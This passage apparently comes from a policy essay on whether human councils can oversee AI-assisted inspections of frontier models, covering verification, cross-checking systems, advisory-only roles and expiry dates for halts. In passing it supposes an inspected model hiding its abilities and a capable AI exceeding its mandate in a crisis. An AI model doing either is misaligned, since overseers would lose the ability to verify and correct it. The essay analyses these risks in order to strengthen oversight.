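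Defenders of human oversight can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If the AI reports that the Lyon model can break into a bank's computers, the inspectors can ask for a demonstration on a test system. This is a good reply for dangers that someone can demonstrate, but it helps little when the AI reports that a model is hiding its abilities or is safe.

The council and the tribunal could also use different AI systems, and the company could bring its own. Rost suggests that several systems checking one another might solve part of the problem. They would catch some mistakes, but systems trained on similar data may share blind spots, and when two systems disagree, a person still has to decide which to believe.

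Another reply is that AI should only advise. Rost describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits and the program did not determine the sentence. That can work when judges can form their own view of the defendant. Rost expects a much more capable system to be harder to limit, because legislatures would give it more work after it had done well, it would exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and the boundaries of its task would be unclear from the start.

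Expiry dates would limit how long a mistake could last, and a council can let a halt lapse without understanding the analysis behind it. But a council that cannot tell whether the model is dangerous does not know whether to extend the halt or let it lapse, so it would have influence without control in Pettit's sense.

The seriousness of the problem depends partly on why people cannot follow the AI's reasoning. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if all of it were visible. Only the second kind would permanently prevent oversight.

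Scher and colleagues' treaty might keep the gap small, because it would stop developers from building much more capable AI, including any that the authority might use. A milder authority that let development continue would have to examine more capable models every year, and would probably need more help from AI to do so. It could require outside human experts to confirm the evidence before any halt continued past its first fourteen days. This would give the company in Lyon some protection from a mistake that nobody could detect. But sometimes the AI would be right, the experts would be unable to confirm it in time, and a dangerous training run would resume.
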